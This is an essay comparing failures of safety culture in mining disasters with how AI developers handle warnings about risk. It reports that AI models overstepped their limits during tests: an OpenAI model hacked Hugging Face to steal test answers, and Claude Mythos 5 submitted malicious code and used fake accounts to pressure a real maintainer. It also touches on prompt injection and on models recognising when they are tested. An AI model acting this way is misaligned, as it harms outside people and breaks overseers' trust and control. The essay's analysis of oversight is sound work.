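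The mine investigated the exceedances, and Martin and Clough judged most of the 2019 investigations robust and frank. The immediate causes varied from falling rock to low air pressure, but the mine's own investigators kept finding the same underlying problem. The mine was cutting coal faster than its drainage system could remove the gas. On the panel that exploded, the system could handle the gas from about 10,000 tonnes of coal a day, but the mine frequently produced between 15,000 and 20,000. Extra drainage equipment was not due until June.

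In early May, emails among the mine's leaders described the gas as "almost to the point of bordering on being unmanageable". Someone raised the possibility of mining less, but nobody pursued it, and the site's senior executive wanted to "keep cutting" to get through a stretch of unstable rock.

On the four points, Grosvenor looks more like NASA than like Gretley, because people recognized the sign, it recurred, and they analysed it formally. But NASA's engineers concluded that the risk was acceptable, whereas Grosvenor carried on unchanged although its investigators had correctly concluded that the drainage was inadequate. Neither denial nor normalization of deviance quite describes that response.

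Hopkins (2022), in *Submission to the Inquiry into Coal Mining Industry Safety*, explains it by the structure of the owner, Anglo American. Headquarters in London pushed for production, and mine managers felt that pressure through monthly reviews and their pay. They faced no comparable pressure to control the risk of an explosion, and they came to view exceedances as a nuisance. The company's safety indicators did not cover explosion risk, which helps explain why senior managers sincerely believed the company was safe.

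The company's technical experts could advise the mine but not overrule it. The head of technical services in Brisbane recommended three horizontal boreholes to drain a coal seam above the one being mined. The mine reduced the number to two, abandoned one partway through and never began the other. Ventilation officers answered to the mine manager, and Grosvenor went through five of them in 19 months. Hopkins's inquiries suggested that they resigned when they found they had too little influence to do the job.

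Hopkins therefore proposes a second chain of command. Technical staff would sit on each manager's team but report to senior technical staff, and so on up to an executive with direct access to the chief executive and the board. The technical staff would receive no bonus for production. BP adopted a structure like this after its 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, and Hopkins told Kerin that process safety there improved significantly. But this evidence comes from one company after a disaster that nearly destroyed it, and Hopkins also observed that companies in this position tend to slip back as memories fade.

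He would also make exceedances a factor in managers' bonuses. Managers tend to manipulate any figure that affects their pay, but he thinks exceedances are harder to hide because sensors record them automatically. There is some reason to doubt this, since Martin and Clough note that an inspection in December 2016 found that the Grosvenor mine had failed to report a number of exceedances.

These proposals depend on senior managers. Hopkins said in *An alternate view on safety* (Furness, 2018) that without support from the top "it's hopeless". But in a culture of denial, senior managers are the source of the problem, which is presumably why he wants Queensland to impose the second chain of command on parent companies by law.

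The law had not been enough at Grosvenor. Three days before mining began on the last panel, the mine sent the state's inspectors documents that still described the horizontal boreholes, although it had already abandoned them and had not reassessed the risk without them. The inspectors had discussed gas with the mine many times, but Martin and Clough found that the inspectors had given the last panel too little attention and should have investigated the rate of production.

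Vaughan would also start with an organization's leaders, who she argues must match their goals to their resources or give up some of the work. At Grosvenor, that would have meant a lower production target until the new drainage arrived. She would be slower than Hopkins to restructure the organization, since she warns that structural changes can alter a culture in unexpected ways and wants research on the safety effects first. The researchers would study what an exceedance had come to mean to the people who dealt with them every week. According to Martin and Clough, Anglo put some exceedances in a separate class of incident, which probably made them seem less serious.

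Hopkins's remedy is more direct than Vaughan's for Grosvenor. People at the mine already understood the problem, but they needed someone with the authority to slow production. A hazard management plan could have provided part of that authority by capping output at what the drainage could handle. A similar limit for the O-rings would have been harder to write, because the engineers did not yet know that cold was the danger.

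## Whether AI developers discount warnings in the same way

Writers on AI developers have not widely adopted Hopkins's term, so no body of research supports the analogy between these companies and the mines at Moura and Gretley. Writers on AI have borrowed from Vaughan instead. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI model will read. Rehberger argues that companies let models act on untrusted text, usually suffer no harm, and become less careful because "it worked last time". This pattern is looser than Vaughan's idea because it involves no formal analysis of the danger. It also concerns product security, a narrower subject than the catastrophes that AI developers' own staff warn about.

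The phrase "AI denialism" is closer to Hopkins's wording but no closer to his meaning. It comes from Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column written after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. The columnist complained that few people would acknowledge what this implied, whereas Hopkins was describing the shared beliefs of managers.

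The test drawn from the mines and Longford can still be applied to AI developers. The test is whether a warning reached someone who could act on it, whether the reply assumed the very point the warning had questioned, whether anyone actually checked, and whether people reconsidered when the warning sign recurred.

### Staff who warned and left

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had lost out to products. In June, 13 people signed a letter asking AI developers not to retaliate against employees who raised safety concerns. The New York Post (2024) reported that they also wanted an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public.

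According to CoinGeek, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they criticized the company, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, stood to lose $1.7 million. The chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the terms and promised to scrap them. Such terms suppress warnings whether or not managers believe them.

Later warnings were broader. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at the AI developer Anthropic, resigned with a letter in which he wrote that "the world is in peril". His letter was more about the state of the world than about any hazard the company could have inspected. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government in a letter for a way to pace AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (MINT Research, *Regulation and Frontier Governance*, 2026). Endorsing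 the letter required little of the companies, because it asked the government to act.

In September the researcher Coxon left Anthropic, saying that the people developing AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Anthropic responded by stressing the kind of models it was building.

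If Marks is right, the pattern at Anthropic is the reverse of the one at Gretley, where the mine manager reassured a deputy who was worried about the water. These warnings reached people with authority, many of whom already agreed with them. But a general warning of extinction doesn't identify a particular hazard to investigate, so the replies are weak evidence of how a company treats a specific report of danger.

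### How fast research was speeding up

A more specific warning concerned AI's contribution to AI research. Anthropic's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards, sets a threshold for this. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as two years would have brought at the earlier pace, and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

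METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already criticized the evidence in Anthropic's February report on these risks. METR (2026) objected that a staff survey was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report did not adequately establish this, and recommended measures that would reveal acceleration sooner.

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had brought a significant speed-up but had not yet doubled the earlier pace. The company was less sure in a private version that it gave METR. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was a speed-up factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of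 the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording mattered because it left out how close Anthropic thought it might be to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

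METR also published a wider assessment that day. Most of its team judged that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80 per cent of the increase to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project.

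Anthropic's position changed within about two weeks. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. It said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy for this situation includes recording critical development work and using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and models.

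Anthropic's response was not much like the one at Gretley, because it answered the warning with measurements, let outsiders examine them and changed its conclusion within three months. Its problem was closer to the one at Longford, where Esso's lost-time injury rate could not reveal a major hazard before an accident. Anthropic concedes that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is finished. Managers were not the only people who underestimated the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

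### An attack during a safety test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what AI models could do if misused. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the institute reviewed 122 runs of one hacking exercise and found that in 10 of them a model had acted against real people or organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

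Anthropic's first reply was about the testing. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Anthropic had some grounds for this, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking, and it accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The model might also have taken everything for a simulation. The incident therefore had a possible innocent explanation, which is the first item on Hopkins's list of ways to dismiss a warning.

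Both organizations investigated further. On 23 October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which describes replaying the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, which counts heavily against the innocent explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, covered nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 had exceeded the exercise's limits. The company called the conduct in the worst one "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI strengthened its isolation and monitoring of models under test and stopped leaving internet access on by default.

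Anthropic does well here on the test for denial. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute still disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. If awareness explains it, good results in later tests would reassure people without showing how the models act outside tests.

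Anthropic had missed earlier signs of the same kind. In July it searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It overlooked a fourth, from January, and came across the relevant records only in August, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to some 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. For seven months the January break-in, like the ice on Longford's pipes, was a warning that nobody had collected, though Anthropic's response was far more thorough than Esso's.

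### A scientist who rejects the danger

Yann LeCun is the best-known senior researcher to have dismissed catastrophic risk while working for an AI developer. When Leike resigned in 2024, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that researchers needed some hint of how to build a system smarter than a house cat before worrying about how to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun has long argued that language models do not understand the physical world and cannot plan well, and that engineers will build controls into better systems as they design them. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company to build such systems.

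*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a fuller case for calm from outside the companies. It accepts that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but treats it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. On this view, institutions will have time to adapt, and a forecast of superintelligence is not a warning sign.

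LeCun made two claims in his reply to Leike. The claim about capability could be checked, and events have made it less reassuring, since Mythos 5 did not need a cat's grasp of the physical world to attack a software project. The claim that engineers will build in control as they go is harder to check, and it assumes much of what Leike doubted. In this it resembles the answer of the mine manager at Gretley, who cited the plan when he was asked a question about it.

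But LeCun argued in public, where others could answer him, and his reasons were technical. Hopkins also uses "culture" to mean something a group shares, so the opinions of one scientist, even a senior one, cannot show how Meta's managers treated reports of danger from their own staff.

### Leaders who expect disaster

Some leaders of AI developers often talk about disaster, which is the most obvious objection to the analogy. The day before Coxon's statement, OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for the rapid rise of AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as intended). He said that no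 incident had prompted the delay. Managers who believed "it couldn't happen here" would have had no reason to wait. However, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The Moura case complicates this objection, because managers there knew that local mines could explode but trusted their own methods to prevent an explosion. An AI developer could likewise accept that AI may cause a catastrophe but still discount particular warnings because it trusts its own safeguards.

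There is some evidence that AI developers discount warnings in the same way. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers for catching dangerous requests had had a gap for eleven months without anyone there noticing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases part of its case that new models have no severe hidden flaws on experience with earlier ones. That kind of reasoning from precedent helped lead NASA's engineers to accept damaged O-rings.

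Anthropic also stated its confidence in writing, where others could criticize it. It listed limitations, including that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models might recognize tests more often than the company believed. Nobody at Moura had written down the six-month limit with a list of reasons it might be wrong. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Trust in safeguards may explain why a developer misses a gap in one of its filters, but it does not explain why people like Hubinger continue towards superintelligence when they think nobody yet has a plan to make it safe.

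Competition explains that better. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October, it said that using AI to improve AI was essential to its business and that it would lose to rivals without it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, inferred from the filing that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The November delay shows that it could slow down a little on its own. A developer that considers AI dangerous may still decide that someone will build it anyway and that a careful company should be among the leaders. People can hold this view sincerely, but it can also be convenient, because they can then treat every warning as a reason to stay ahead.

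Grosvenor, where managers kept cutting coal although they knew the drainage could not cope, is therefore a closer match for AI developers than Moura. Deliberate risk-taking explains more of what Anthropic and OpenAI say publicly than denial does. But it leaves much unexplained, as market pressure did at Longford, because competing companies have made different choices about what to disclose and when to wait.

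### Disputed signs and voluntary evidence

Everyone at Gretley agreed that an inrush of water would be a disaster, and a borehole could have shown whether the danger was near. AI experts don't agree on which danger to look for. Paul's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* quotes the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who considers the companies' dire statements "just a form of bluffing" that hides the technology's present harms. On that view, a chief executive who predicts extinction is advertising. People who think the predictions are right will see sceptics like Rushkoff as part of the denial.

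People disagree less about specific events. They can accept that a model created fake accounts, or that a filter had a gap, without taking a view on extinction. Reports of such events are the best material for comparison with Hopkins's cases, because someone can check them and others can see the result.

Outsiders learn of such events mostly when a company lets them. Hopkins had the published evidence of the Moura inquiry, but no inquiry has compelled an AI developer to produce anything comparable. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic from August to October 2026. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company could decline individual requests and redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

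Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The redactions differ from Esso's alleged advice to keep damaging facts out of emails, because METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but Anthropic made no redactions to it.

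METR's inquiry into the four break-ins also depends on a signed agreement, which lasts eight weeks unless Anthropic and METR both agree to extend it. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic instead.

Voluntary disclosure also distorts the comparison between companies. Much of the evidence here comes from Anthropic because it publishes a lot about its own failures. A developer that published less would look better. A culture of denial could even be strongest in a company that had never searched its records.

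### Safety frameworks and the new state laws

A safety framework resembles the hazard management plans that Queensland required after Moura, since both specify in advance how to respond to a warning. Anthropic's threshold partly worked this way, because it gave METR a definite standard to judge the company by.

Anthropic's policy defines the required response less precisely than the threshold that triggers it. Meeting the threshold commits the company to more recording, security research and testing, but not to stopping. The policy also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, and it updated this threshold between its February and August reports.

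Hopkins wanted someone outside the company to enforce such plans, and three American states have begun to legislate for this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of such a developer's revenue. A similar Illinois law starts in 2027. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, which Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes as a first for a state.

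The reporting rules address the kind of failure that happened at Longford, where nobody recorded the ice, and whistleblower protection addresses the kind that happened at OpenAI in 2024. The Illinois audits are closest to what Hopkins recommends. But these laws mainly require developers to publish their plans, follow them and report what goes wrong, which is less than a safety case involves.

AI developers' safety frameworks have no clear counterpart to Hopkins's second chain of command, in which technical staff are independent of production managers. At Anthropic, the officer responsible for the safety framework is a co-founder, who probably has more authority than the Grosvenor mine's ventilation officers had, and also a much larger stake in the company's growth.
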